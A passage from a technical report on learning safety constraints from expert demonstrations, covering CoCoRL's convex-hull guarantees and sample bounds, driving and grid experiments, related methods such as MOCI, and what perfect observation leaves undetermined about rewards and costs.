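A policy that never crosses but cuts the corner on 20% of walks is outside. The only weights that add up to 1 and produce $(0,\,0.2)$ are 0.6, $-0.4$ and 0.8, and one of them is negative. CoCoRL therefore rules out this policy, although its true cost is only 0.1. The sides of the triangle show why:

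| Side of the triangle | Inferred constraint | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Second to third walker | $x+\tfrac12y\le\tfrac14$ | The true rule |
| First to second walker | $x\le 2y$ | At most two crossings per cut corner |
| First to third walker | $y\le 3x$ | At most three cut corners per crossing |

The policy that only cuts corners breaks the last of these rules. No gardener would make such a rule, but the learner can't tell which side of the triangle comes from the gardener and which two come from having seen only three people. The triangle covers 40% of the truly safe region.

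### Why the hull cannot be larger

Lindner and colleagues prove that CoCoRL excludes only policies that could be unsafe. For any policy outside the hull, there are constraints and rewards under which all the demonstrations are optimal but that policy is unsafe (Corollary 1). The inferred constraints are an example, because every demonstration satisfies them and any policy outside the hull violates at least one. Under these constraints, each demonstration at a corner of the hull is optimal for some reward, and one in the interior is optimal if its reward is constant.

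In the example, a rule that allows at most three cut corners per crossing would explain the behavior of all three walkers. If that were the real rule, a learner that only cut corners would break it. A learner that has to be safe under every explanation of the data must therefore stay within the hull.

Demonstrations from optimal experts can also show that some policies are unsafe. Suppose we know that the second walker acted optimally for a reward that differs between the options. Now consider a policy of crossing on half of all walks and cutting the corner on a fifth. If this policy were safe, the second walker's point would lie strictly inside the safe region, so a small move in any direction would also be safe. One of those moves would have earned more reward, which contradicts the walker's optimality, so the policy must be unsafe. The demonstrations usually leave the safety of some policies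 undetermined, and CoCoRL avoids those policies.

The guarantee holds only if every demonstration is safe. If one careless walker crosses on 60% of walks, the hull extends to include that behavior. An equal mix of this walker and the one who stays on the path then crosses on 30% of walks, which is over the budget. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge this assumption as a limitation.

### How many demonstrations are enough

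A safe learner may still earn less reward than it safely could. Lindner and colleagues measure this shortfall as regret, which is the reward of the best safe policy minus the reward of the best policy in the hull. If crossing saves 3 steps and cutting the corner saves 2, the third walker saves an average of 0.9 steps per walk. The best safe policy cuts the corner on half of all walks and saves an average of 1.0, so the regret is 0.1 steps per walk.

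The best policy in the hull here is one of the walkers because a weighted sum of features reaches its maximum over a polytope at a corner, and the corners of the hull are demonstrations. Whenever the reward depends only on the features that define the hull, CoCoRL can do no better than the best-scoring demonstration. The best safe policy is also at a corner of the true safe region, so the learner has zero regret once an expert has demonstrated that corner.

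The first convergence theorem assumes that each expert is exactly optimal and that the rewards, including the new one, come independently from one distribution. If the true safe region has at most $N$ corners, the chance of any regret on the new task is at most $\delta$ after

$$k\ge\frac{\ln(\delta/N)}{\ln(1-\delta/N)}$$

demonstrations. To see why, suppose a corner is the best choice with probability $p$. The learner gets it wrong if the new task needs this corner and no earlier task did, which has probability $p(1-p)^k$. If $p$ is below $\delta/N$, this is small because the corner is rarely needed. If $p$ is larger, the formula makes $(1-p)^k$ at most $\delta/N$. Adding up over $N$ corners gives at most $\delta$.

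The safe region on the lawn has three corners, so for $\delta=0.05$ the formula requires 244 demonstrations. This is a worst case over all distributions of errands. If each corner is the best choice on a third of all errands, 8 demonstrations are enough.

The number of corners is a greater problem in larger tasks. With $n$ constraints and $d$ features, it can grow like $n^{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}$. For ten constraints, that is on the order of 100 corners with 4 features and ten billion with 20. Corners that no likely reward favors do not add to the regret, so the number that matters may be much smaller.

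The second theorem allows noisy experts, who choose among the safe policies with probability proportional to $e^{\beta G}$, where $G$ is the total reward. The denominator becomes $\ln(1-e^{-\beta d/(1-\gamma)})$. With three corners, two features and $\beta=1$, the bound is 29 demonstrations if only one decision counts ($\gamma=0$), but about two billion if $\gamma=0.9$. The bound gets worse as the experts get more rational, because the proof relies on noise to reach every corner eventually.

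The exponential term stands for the chance that one demonstration lands on a given corner. If experts choose from a continuum of policies, that chance is zero, so the more dependable part of the result is that the average regret goes to zero as demonstrations accumulate. The safety guarantee still holds because it does not depend on the experts being good at their tasks.

So far the learner has known each expert's feature totals exactly. In practice it has to estimate them from recordings, and the estimated hull may include unsafe policies. For example, the second walker crosses on 20% of walks, but there is about a one in eight chance that 10 recorded walks include at least 4 crossings. The learner would then treat crossing on 40% of walks as safe.

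Lindner and colleagues prove that enough recordings of each expert keep the excess cost in the whole estimated hull below $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. For tasks with a single decision, the number required is

$$\frac{d\,\ln(nk/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}.$$

For the three walkers, with $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is about 410 walks each. The learner can also draw a margin of error around each demonstration and keep only the policies that stay in the hull wherever the true points lie within those margins. This removes the excess $\epsilon$ but takes more computation and can make the learner overly cautious.

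### Experiments on grids

The first experiment used small grids with 100 random seeds. The agent could move in four directions or stay put, and the features counted every combination of cell and action. In the first of three settings, the new rewards came from the same distribution as the experts' rewards. The second moved the goals to new cells but kept the constraints. In the third, the experts had acted in a grid where every move succeeded, while the learner was tested in one where 20% of moves were random.

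CoCoRL returned safe policies in all three settings. Lindner and colleagues report that it also approached the best safe return as the number of demonstrations grew, which the convergence theorem predicts only for the first setting. The three IRL baselines described earlier all violated the constraints, though they came closest to safety in the first setting. The baseline with the true rewards earned a high return by exceeding the budgets. Replacing maximum entropy IRL with an older method, maximum margin IRL, did not help.

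The grids are a weak test of CoCoRL itself. The features record everything the reward depends on, so as long as the dynamics stay the same, the best policy in the hull is always one of the demonstrated policies. CoCoRL is therefore safe by construction in the first two settings. Copying the pooled demonstrations would also be safe, because it reproduces their average, which is inside the hull. But copying doesn't take the new reward into account, whereas CoCoRL at least chooses the demonstrated policy that scores highest under that reward.

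### Driving through an intersection

The second experiment is more informative because the learner had to find new behavior. It used highway-env, a two-dimensional driving simulator, in which a car at a four-way intersection could turn left, turn right or go straight. Simulated drivers differed in their destination and in their preferences about speed and heading. They shared limits on how often four things could happen. They could speed or follow too closely on up to 20% of steps each, leave the road on 10%, and collide on 5%. (The last two budgets would be alarming in a real car, so "safe" here means only that the driver stayed within them.)

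The demonstrations contained only left and right turns, and the new task was going straight. For the changed dynamics, the experts drove among defensive drivers who kept large distances, and the learner had to drive among aggressive ones. Each setting used five random seeds.

CoCoRL stayed within the budgets in all three settings and reached a high return with about 200 demonstrations. An IRL baseline that was given the rewards also reached a decent return, but it was often unsafe. It usually avoided crashes, which lower the reward anyway, but not speeding or getting too close to other cars. On the new task it violated the constraints much more often, probably because the learned penalty was the wrong size for that task's reward. It also took about 20 hours per run, compared with 5 for CoCoRL, because it had to optimize a driving policy again at every step of learning.

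Some of CoCoRL's safety came from a fallback. The optimizer searched for a policy by random sampling, and when the hull was small it sometimes found no policy inside it. The car then used a default controller that stops before the intersection and earns no reward. Lindner and colleagues checked that every policy found inside the hull was safe. But the fallback requires knowledge beyond the demonstrations, because someone has to provide a safe controller with no demonstration to confirm that it is safe.

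The choice of features helped even more. Lindner and colleagues built the hull from only the four unwanted events and left out destination, speed and heading. If destination had been a feature, every demonstration, and therefore every policy in the hull, would have had a total of zero for going straight, so the learner could never have gone straight. The successful transfer therefore depended on someone specifying in advance that the choice of destination is harmless.

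### What the proof covers when the dynamics change

The theorems assume fixed dynamics, but the safety argument can also apply when the dynamics change. The inequality $\phi_i\cdot\mathbf f(\pi)\le b_i$ constrains feature totals, regardless of how the agent produces them. If the cost weights and budgets stay the same, a policy is safe under the new dynamics when its feature totals lie in the old hull. The check on the driving policies is consistent with this.

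However, repeating a demonstrated policy may no longer be safe. Suppose frost makes walkers slip onto the lawn on 10% of the walks where they choose the path. The second walker, who takes the path 70% of the time, now crosses the lawn on 27% of walks instead of 20%. The total cost, including cut corners, rises from 0.25 to 0.32 and exceeds the budget.

The learner therefore has to work out the feature totals under the new dynamics, which requires a model or trying policies out, and trying them out may cause violations. Few or no policies may also remain in the hull. Even a walker who always chooses the path now crosses on 10% of walks and never cuts the corner, which breaks the inferred rule of at most two crossings per cut corner. To stay in the hull, the walker would sometimes have to cut the corner on purpose.

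The problem is worse when the features count every cell and action, as on the grids. With random moves, every policy has some chance of entering every reachable cell, so no policy can be in the hull unless the demonstrations together visited all of those cells. The proof supports the safe results with random moves only to the extent that the demonstrations did so. The convergence theorems and the maximality result have no equally simple extension, because both compare the hull with the set of policies that are safe under the original dynamics.

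### Whether the learner only repeats old behavior

Kim and colleagues call CoCoRL elegant and acknowledge that its main advantage is not needing the reward. But they object that it forces the learner to replay what experts have done, so it cannot meaningfully generalize and may do extremely badly on a new task.

The objection is right when the hull's features include everything the reward depends on, because the learner can then do no better than the best demonstration. Suppose a stream runs through the middle of the lawn, so that crossing takes 7 steps longer than the path, while cutting the corner still saves 2. The best safe policy cuts the corner on half of all walks and saves one step on average. None of the three walkers cut the corner without also crossing, and even the third would lose a tenth of a step on average, so the learner stays on the path and saves nothing.

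The natural reply is the maximality result, which implies that any method that goes beyond the hull must rely on an assumption that the demonstrations don't supply. Kim and colleagues agree that their method relies on such an assumption, since it requires knowing the rewards and a reasonable class of possible constraints. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether such knowledge is available.

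A little prior knowledge about the constraint can greatly expand the set of behavior known to be safe. If we know that the path is harmless and that crossing and cutting corners can only make a walk less safe, then any walker who does no more of either than some safe expert must also be safe. The third walker cut the corner on 30% of walks and crossed on 10%, so cutting it on 30% without ever crossing is safe. On the errand with the stream, this saves 0.6 steps, more than half of the possible saving. CoCoRL does not assume such knowledge by default, so a driver who speeds less than every demonstrated driver would be outside its hull, although nobody would consider that a safety problem.

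Leaving features out, as in the driving experiment, is another way to add knowledge. A hull with fewer features allows more new behavior, but safety then depends more on those features being the right ones.

CoCoRL and the multi-task method by Kim and colleagues also have different guarantees. CoCoRL is safe on every task if its assumptions hold, but its reward is guaranteed only for tasks like those demonstrated. The multi-task method guarantees both safety and reward only on average over such tasks. On an unfamiliar task, CoCoRL may therefore perform poorly, while the multi-task method may be unsafe.

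### From the hull to labeled examples

Computing the hull also becomes infeasible with many features. The running time of Quickhull, the algorithm that CoCoRL uses, can grow like $k^{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}$ for $k$ demonstrations and $d$ features. With 200 demonstrations, that is on the order of 40,000 operations for 4 features and $10^{23}$ for 20.

Chen, As and Krause (2025) ran into this limit when they applied the idea to text in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*. They treat a language model as a policy that chooses one word fragment at a time, and use its internal activations, which have thousands of dimensions, as the features. They train a polytope as a classifier on examples already labeled safe or unsafe, instead of computing a hull. Safe examples should satisfy every face by some margin, and unsafe examples should violate at least one. If the activations leave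 the polytope while the model is writing, the method moves them back with the smallest possible change.

This method loses the two features that made CoCoRL unusual, because it needs unsafe examples and has no proof of safety. On test data, the polytope classified between 84% and 91% of examples correctly, depending on the language model, and an ordinary neural network of the same size did slightly better. The geometry also has a weaker basis. Expected costs are linear in a policy's feature totals, so an average of safe policies must be safe, but there is no similar guarantee that a point halfway between two safe activations is safe. Chen and colleagues rely instead on evidence that language models represent many concepts as directions. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, a follow-up from July 2026, still describes the method as training on labeled safe and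 unsafe samples.

### Experts with unknown and differing preferences

In May 2026, Shah and colleagues addressed the same situation as CoCoRL, in which experts share constraints but have different, unknown preferences. Their method, Multi-Objective Constraint Inference (MOCI), is meant to identify both the preferences and the constraints. It does not require information about which expert produced which recording.

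CoCoRL does need a record of which walks came from the same expert when constraints are soft. A walker who may cross on one walk in ten stays within the budget on average, but the walk with the crossing, taken alone, looks like a policy of always crossing. If the learner treated each walk as coming from a separate expert, its hull would include that policy. This problem does not arise with strict prohibitions, the only kind MOCI handles, because every walk has to obey them.

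MOCI cycles through sorting the recordings into groups, fitting preferences to each group, and forbidding states that no expert visited. The sorting is probabilistic, so an ambiguous recording can influence the preferences of several groups.

When there is only one group, forbidding a state that no recording enters raises the average log-likelihood of a recording by $-\ln(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability that the fitted model would pass through that state. The algorithm forbids the state if this gain exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, it forbids an unvisited state if the model would have entered it more than about 5% of the time. With a threshold of 2, the model would have to enter it more than 86% of the time. Shah and colleagues consider the threshold perhaps the most critical choice in using the method, and warn that a low value makes the algorithm forbid states that the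 experts merely disliked.

On a 5 by 5 grid, MOCI inferred the constraints with a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods. Both earlier methods assume a single known reward, which puts them at a disadvantage on recordings from experts with mixed preferences. Separating the experts into groups probably explains little of MOCI's lead, since MOCI did almost as well with a single group.

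Unlike CoCoRL, the method produces an explicit map of forbidden places and estimates what each group wants. A learner can use the map to plan routes through cells that nobody visited, which CoCoRL would never allow if it used the same cells as features. But the map has no safety guarantee, and someone has to choose the number of groups in advance. Shah and colleagues did not compare the two methods.

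Their results also show how hard it is to separate preferences from prohibitions when both are unknown. Water was off limits to both experts, and MOCI marked it as forbidden, but it also gave water a negative weight in both experts' rewards, as if they disliked it. A more negative fitted weight makes the model less likely to enter water, so the algorithm gains less by forbidding it.

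## What even perfect observation of the expert leaves undetermined

The positions described so far differ partly on what more data would settle. To set aside the problem of small samples, suppose a learner has watched the expert long enough to know the exact probability of every action in every state. More demonstrations of the same kind cannot answer any question still open at that point.

### An expert without constraints

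Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards explain a given policy when the expert has entropy regularization and no constraints. Choose any number $v(s)$ for each state. Exactly one reward then fits the policy and makes $v(s)$ the expert's expected total from state $s$ onward, counting the entropy bonus:

$$r(s,a)=\beta\log\pi_E(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[v(s')\big].$$

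The first term comes from the observed behavior, and the rest is potential shaping. Behavior therefore determines the reward up to shaping and gives no information about $v$. Cao and colleagues explain that a choice reflects the immediate reward plus the value of the state the action leads to, and that an observer sees only the effect of the sum.

Counting gives the same answer. In a grid of 100 cells with four moves in each, a reward consists of 400 numbers. The policy has three free probabilities per cell, or 300 in all, which leaves 100 numbers undetermined, one for each cell.

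On the lawn with $\beta=1$, a walker with a grass penalty of 6 crosses on 4.7% of walks. A learner who knows that each step carries a penalty of 1 can work out that the grass adds 6 in total, but not where on the route the walker incurs it. The penalty could be 6 for stepping onto the grass, 6 for stepping off it, or 3 for each. The difference matters if the lawn turns boggy and half of all attempts to step off fail, so that leaving takes two attempts on average. The walker then crosses on 1.8% of walks if the whole penalty is for stepping on, 0.09% if it is split evenly, and 0.005% if it all applies to each attempt to step off.

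The theorem requires the learner to know $\beta$, because doubling both the reward and $\beta$ leaves the policy unchanged. It also requires the expert to take every action some of the time. If an action has probability zero, its log probability is minus infinity, which is how a strict prohibition would appear in this formula.

### What an active budget hides

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extended this result in 2023 to experts with known constraints and an unknown reward. This reverses the usual setup of ICRL. An engineer might know the speed limit, for example, but not what the drivers want. Their Theorem 4.5 describes every reward that explains such an expert. With entropy regularization and Slater's condition, these are the rewards of the form

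$$r(s,a)=\beta\log\pi_E(a\mid s)+\eta(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\eta(s')\big]+\sum_{i\ \text{active}}\lambda_i\,c_i(s,a),\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0.$$

A constraint is active if the expert uses up its whole budget. The new sum adds any non-negative multiple of each active cost to the reward, and these combinations form a cone. An expert at the limit would incur more of the cost if the rules allowed it. It already takes the costly action as often as it may, so making that action more attractive doesn't change its behavior. If no constraint is active, the sum is empty and the formula reduces to the one by Cao and colleagues.

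The proof is geometric. At the optimum, the objective can increase only in directions that take the occupancy measure out of the permitted set. Three conditions bound that set, and each adds its own ambiguity. The number of visits to a state has to match the number of arrivals, which produces the shaping terms. Each budget in use contributes a multiple of its cost. No action can have a negative probability, so a learner can lower the reward of an untaken action by any amount. Entropy removes this last freedom by making the expert take every action. Without entropy, this freedom produces the inequality in the lawn example.

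The paper's example with two actions illustrates the cone. Action B is worth 2 more than action A, but a cap limits the agent (with $\beta=1$) to choosing B 75% of the time. IRL that ignores the cap estimates the gap as the logarithm of the odds, $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, which is too low by the multiplier of 0.90. A learner who knows about the cap can conclude only that the gap is at least 1.10, since 2, 5 and 500 all fit the behavior equally well.

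| Gap between B and A | Share of B with a cap of 3/4 | With a cap of 1/2 | With no cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 2 (the true gap) | 75% | 50% | 88% |
| 5 | 75% | 50% | 99% |

With one constraint and unchanged dynamics, the ambiguity does no harm when the cap becomes stricter, but it matters when the cap is loosened or removed. The multiplier can only rise as the budget shrinks, and a larger multiplier makes up for whatever multiple of the cost the learner got wrong. Any reward that fits the expert's behavior therefore still works under a stricter cap.

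Even without a constraint, the reward may not be identifiable if the expert does not randomize as entropy regularization predicts. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour remove the cap from the example and replace the entropy bonus with a penalty of half the sum of the squared probabilities. The agent then always chooses B, which is consistent with any reward gap of 1 or more in B's favor. Identification up to shaping thus depends on entropy regularization, and people and controllers may not randomize that way. Unlimited data on them could determine less about the reward than the theorem by Cao and colleagues suggests.

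### What exact transfer requires

Several rewards can fit the expert but lead to different behavior in a new setting. Theorem 4.12 by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour shows that the fitted rewards all lead to the same behavior, for every budget and for all transition probabilities in a neighborhood of the original ones, however small, if and only if each equals the true reward plus a constant. The theorem assumes that Slater's condition holds and that the class of candidate rewards contains the true one. It also requires a strictly convex regularizer whose slope grows without limit as the probability of any action approaches zero, as it does for entropy.

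The proof first loosens the budgets until none is active, so that only the transition probabilities matter. A shaping term is harmless only under the dynamics it was calculated for. The proof constructs two environments with the same chain of states and two actions. In one, the first action stays put and the second moves along the chain, and in the other the actions are swapped. Only constant terms are harmless in both environments. Mixing a small amount of these dynamics into the original ones preserves this property, except possibly at finitely many mixing proportions, so suitable pairs exist arbitrarily close to the original environment.

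This rules out exact transfer, but small changes may have little effect. If only one attempt in a hundred to step off the grass fails, a penalty of 6 per attempt adds up to an average of 6.06 by the time the walker gets off, and the walker behaves almost as before. The theorem also covers all budgets at once, including budgets too large to constrain anything, and many applications don't need that full range.

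When any reward is a candidate and there is more than one state, the condition always fails, because shaping leaves a free number for every state. The learner has to restrict the class of rewards. Suppose that every candidate is a weighted sum of known features, which form the columns of a matrix $\Phi$. Let the columns of $E-\gamma P$ generate the shaping terms and let the columns of $C$ be the costs. Proposition 4.14 states that only the true reward fits if

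$$\operatorname{rank}\big[\Phi,\;E-\gamma P,\;C\big]=\operatorname{rank}\Phi+\operatorname{rank}\big[E-\gamma P,\;C\big].$$

The zero reward must be the only candidate that is a combination of shaping terms and costs. A computer can check this easily if the dynamics and the constraints are known.

The rank condition is hard to meet. In the example with two actions, constants and the cost of B generate every possible reward, so no restricted class passes. In general, a class fails if it contains a reward that expresses a liking or dislike for exactly what the constraint limits. But a learner needs such a reward among the candidates to find out whether the expert dislikes a restricted area. The condition therefore makes the reward identifiable partly by assuming an answer to this report's opening question of whether the expert avoids a place because it must or because it wants to.

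### Lifting the constraints on a grid

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the theory on the 36-cell grid with two restricted rectangles described earlier. The expert earned 0.5 in each of two cells and nothing elsewhere, and one move in ten went to a random neighboring cell. The rank condition holds for the class of rewards that vary only on the 20 boundary cells, but it fails when rewards can vary on all 36, because that class includes a penalty on a restricted rectangle.

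After training, the researchers lifted the constraints and compared each learner with what the expert would do:

| Learner | Cells on which the reward can vary | Total difference in occupancy | Loss in the regularized objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the constraints | 20 | 0.0000001 | Practically 0 |
| Knows the constraints | 36 | 0.021 | 0.0017 |
| Ignores the constraints | 20 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
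| Ignores the constraints | 36 | 0.28 | 0.59 |

A difference of 0.28 means the learner spends 14% of its discounted time in the wrong places or on the wrong actions. Among the learners that ignored the constraints, the one with the larger class of rewards imitated the original behavior about ten times more closely but transferred worse. It was flexible enough to build the effect of the constraints into its reward, and that effect remained when the constraints were gone.

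The learner that knew the constraints and used the larger class did better than the theory guarantees. While a budget is active, a bonus of any size for entering the restricted cells fits the expert's behavior equally well, and a large bonus would lead the agent into those cells if the constraints were removed. But the algorithm started from a reward of zero and happened to stop near the true reward.

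In a further test, the learners had 10 to 10,000 demonstrations instead of the expert's exact occupancy measure. As the data grew, the policies approached the expert's if the learner took the constraints into account. How close the rewards came to the true one depended heavily on how the learner limited the reward weights, a choice unrelated to the data. Limiting the sum of the weights' absolute values gave much better rewards than limiting the sum of their squares. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect this is because the first limit favors rewards that are zero in most places, as the true reward was.

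More data does improve the learned policy. For 36 such features, their bound requires about 23,000 demonstrations to come within 0.1 of the expert's objective with 95% probability, and halving the error takes four times as many. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by the same two researchers, has since reduced that to about twice as many. Its bound on the error in the reward itself weights each direction by the curvature of the learning objective. Directions that do not affect the expert's behavior have zero curvature, so the bound does not limit the error in them.

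A learner who can get no further information still has to choose among the rewards that fit. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, divide existing methods into those that pick any fitting reward, those that plan for the worst one, and those that average them. They prefer averaging, but show that a common version, which treats all rewards between -1 and 1 as equally likely, favors some expert policies over others before there is any data. They correct this by averaging over a different bounded set, and then plan with the average reward under the new dynamics and any known budget.

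For an expert with entropy regularization, their average after rescaling is $\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$, which is the formula by Cao and colleagues with $v=0$ everywhere. On the lawn, this puts the whole penalty on the decision at the gate and gives every forced step zero reward. A bog would then not change how attractive crossing looks. In simulations on grids of 100 cells, where the new environment reversed the effect of every arrow, the resulting policies mostly tried to repeat the expert's actions. The average is a reasonable default when nothing else is available, but it leaves the true reward as uncertain as before.

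### When the reward is known and the constraint is not

ICRL faces the opposite problem, and the same formulas give the answer. Suppose there is one constraint and the expert has entropy regularization. By strong duality, the expert behaves as if it had no constraint and its reward were $r-\lambda^*c$. Putting this reward into the formula by Cao and colleagues and solving for the cost gives

$$\lambda^*c(s,a)=r(s,a)-\beta\log\pi_E(a\mid s)-\eta(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\eta(s')\big].$$

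The learner knows everything on the right except $\eta$. Perfect observation therefore determines the product of the multiplier and the cost, up to shaping, but not the multiplier or the cost separately. Any cost that satisfies the equation with a positive multiplier explains the expert's behavior, as long as the budget equals the expert's expected cost.

For the walker who crosses the lawn on one walk in ten, with $\beta=1$, the product for the whole crossing is 5.2, as before. Several accounts of the rule give exactly this number:

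- Each crossing costs 1, the budget is 0.1, and the multiplier is 5.2.
- Each crossing costs 5.2, the budget is 0.52, and the multiplier is 1.
- There is no budget, and the walker dislikes crossing by 5.2.

When the budget is not active, the multiplier is zero and the learner finds out even less. A suitable $\eta$ can then make the right-hand side zero, and the cost could be any whose budget the expert does not exceed. With several active constraints, the learner can see only the weighted sum $\sum_i\lambda_i^*c_i$. A walker with separate budgets for the grass and the flower bed looks the same as a walker with a single budget for a weighted mixture of the two.

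For a grid of 100 cells, the geometric condition discussed earlier needed about 300 experts because it uses only one fact about each expert, that its total cost equals the budget. The formula here can determine the cost this far from one expert because it uses all 300 of that expert's free action probabilities.

But it requires exact knowledge of the reward and of $\beta$. If the walker's $\beta$ is really 2, the product is 7.4 instead of 5.2. Any error in the assumed reward, unless it amounts to shaping, passes directly into the inferred cost. Rare actions are also a problem, because the logarithm magnifies small differences between small probabilities. The product differs by 2.3 between a walker who crosses once in 1,000 walks and one who crosses once in 10,000, and a learner would need thousands of walks to tell them apart. The derivation does not cover strict prohibitions, because they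 violate Slater's condition.

A second task with a known reward can distinguish a budget from a fixed penalty. On the errand where crossing saves 20 steps, the product rises to 22.2 for the walker with the budget and stays at 5.2 for the walker with the fixed penalty. The test works whenever the multiplier differs between the tasks, but it requires exact knowledge of both rewards.

### Experts in several environments

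Shaping depends on the transition probabilities, so observing an expert with the same reward in a second environment can remove the ambiguity that shaping creates. Cao and colleagues proved that the reward is identifiable up to a constant if the two experts' dynamics or discount factors differ enough.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned "differ enough" into a condition that a computer can check. Let $P_a^1$ and $P_a^2$ be the matrices of transition probabilities for action $a$ in the two environments. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

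$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_m} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_m}\end{pmatrix}=2|S|-1,$$

where $m$ is the number of actions. Each expert leaves one unknown number per state, so there are $2|S|$ unknowns. Because the reward is the same for both, the two versions of the formula must agree for every state and action, which gives $|S|\,m$ equations. For the grid of 100 cells, that is 400 equations for 200 unknowns, and 199 of them have to be independent. The missing one corresponds to adding a constant to the reward, which never affects behavior.

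The three ways of dividing the penalty lead to the same crossing rate on dry ground but different rates on boggy ground, so observing a second walker on the boggy lawn reveals which is right.

Observing two experts under the same dynamics can also be enough if one is more patient than the other. The impatient expert gives less weight to where an action leads, which helps to separate the immediate reward from the value of what follows. Rolland and colleagues show that this works if the actions differ enough in their effects. Specifically, when the differences between one action's transition matrix and each of the others are stacked, the resulting matrix must have rank $|S|-1$.

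In some environments, no number of experts is enough to identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any problem in which part of the state changes by itself, such as the weather or a stock market too large for the agent to influence. A walker may enjoy sunshine, but this preference doesn't affect their choices because they can't control the weather. Not knowing about the preference is harmless as long as nobody can. Rolland and colleagues therefore also give a condition under which a reward fitted to two experts leads to optimal behavior in a third environment, even if the reward remains ambiguous.

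Passing the rank condition is usually easy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that an arbitrarily small change to the dynamics can make any failing pair of environments pass. But a pair that barely passes is of little use with real data. Suppose that only 1% of attempts to step off the lawn fail. A walker penalized only for stepping on then crosses on 4.70% of walks, and one penalized only for stepping off crosses on 4.43%. It would take roughly 25,000 walks for that difference to exceed two standard errors, compared with a few hundred for the real bog.

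A follow-up by the same two researchers, *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), measures this difference between environments with principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines to higher-dimensional spaces. The shaping terms of each environment form such a space. These spaces all contain the constants, so the smallest angle between any two is always zero. The larger the second-smallest angle is, the better a reward learned from both experts transfers to a new environment.

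In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (November 2026) study which environments to use when demonstrations are hard to obtain. A robotics lab can easily change an object's weight or friction but needs a skilled operator for each recording. Their algorithm cycles through all the available environments until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then requests each new demonstration in the environment expected to provide the most new information, which is one where the best policy depends strongly on aspects of the reward that earlier demonstrations left uncertain.

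After $n$ requests, the largest loss across the available environments shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of how many environments there are. The same rate holds for environments outside the set, except for an error that more demonstrations from the set cannot remove. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn a reward that transferred equally well. The guarantees assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows how random the expert's choices are. If the expert is not quite optimal, the error grows in proportion to the expert's shortfall.

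### Several environments and an unknown budget

The results on several experts assume the experts have no constraints. In 2023 Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour suggested, as future work, combining experts with different dynamics and constraints. Part of the answer follows from the formulas above. If two experts in different environments share an unknown reward $r$ and an unknown cost $c$, one behaves as if its reward were $r-\lambda_1c$ and the other as if it were $r-\lambda_2c$.

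If the cost is a fixed penalty, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are equal, and a single reward explains both experts. If the cost is limited by a budget, the multipliers will usually differ. When they differ, a single reward can explain both experts only if $c$ is a sum of shaping terms from the two environments. On the grid with 100 cells, such sums span at most 199 of the 400 dimensions, so for most costs no single reward fits. This is consistent with the theorem by Cao and colleagues, which states that the reward consistent with both experts is either unique up to a constant or does not exist.

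Observing the expert exactly in two environments could therefore show that a fixed reward cannot fully explain the behavior, even when the reward is unknown. It would not prove that a budget is the reason, because the same mismatch would appear if the expert chose more randomly in one environment than in the other, or if the expert's choices did not follow the entropy model at all.

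## Whether an avoided region is forbidden or merely useless

An expert stays out of most places because it has no reason to go there. Nobody walks behind the shed on the way from the gate to the door, whether or not a rule forbids it. Liu and colleagues, however, write when introducing their benchmark's robot tasks that if no expert visited some places, it is reasonable to infer that those places must be unsafe. The same inference produced the false walls in the ant maze. To tell a forbidden place from a useless one, a learner also has to know what the expert would have gained by going there.

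### Three classes of places

If the learner knows the reward and the dynamics, the expert is optimal, and the constraint is strict, then every place falls into one of three classes. Suppose the lawn example also has a bench off to the side, and reaching the door by way of the bench takes 9 steps.

| Place | Shortest route through it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The path (visited) | 5 steps | It is allowed |
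| The grass (unvisited, on a better route) | 2 steps | Something on that route is forbidden |
| The bench (unvisited, on no better route) | 9 steps | Nothing |

The middle class tells us that there is a violation, but not where. If a better route passes through ten unvisited places, 1,023 different combinations of forbidden places would explain the refusal, and the alternating algorithm in Liu and colleagues' survey has to guess among them. (As before, a strong enough dislike would explain the refusal too. The expert may also avoid a harmless place because a violation is unavoidable from there.)

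The bench may also be forbidden, but we couldn't find that out by watching this errand, no matter how many times we watched. Scobee and Sastry had the same problem with a simulated agent that crossed a grid of 81 cells from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The agent could move in eight directions, and one of the true rules prohibited moving diagonally up and to the left. Their algorithm found other rules from 100 demonstrations but not this one, because an agent heading right would almost never make that move. For the same reason, missing the rule does no harm on this task.

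The first class is less clear if the constraint is soft, because a visit may have used up part of a budget. A noisy expert would sometimes take a slightly worse route, which makes the boundary between the other two classes harder to draw. The learner then has to estimate how unlikely it is that the expert never did.

### The smallest constraint that explains the data

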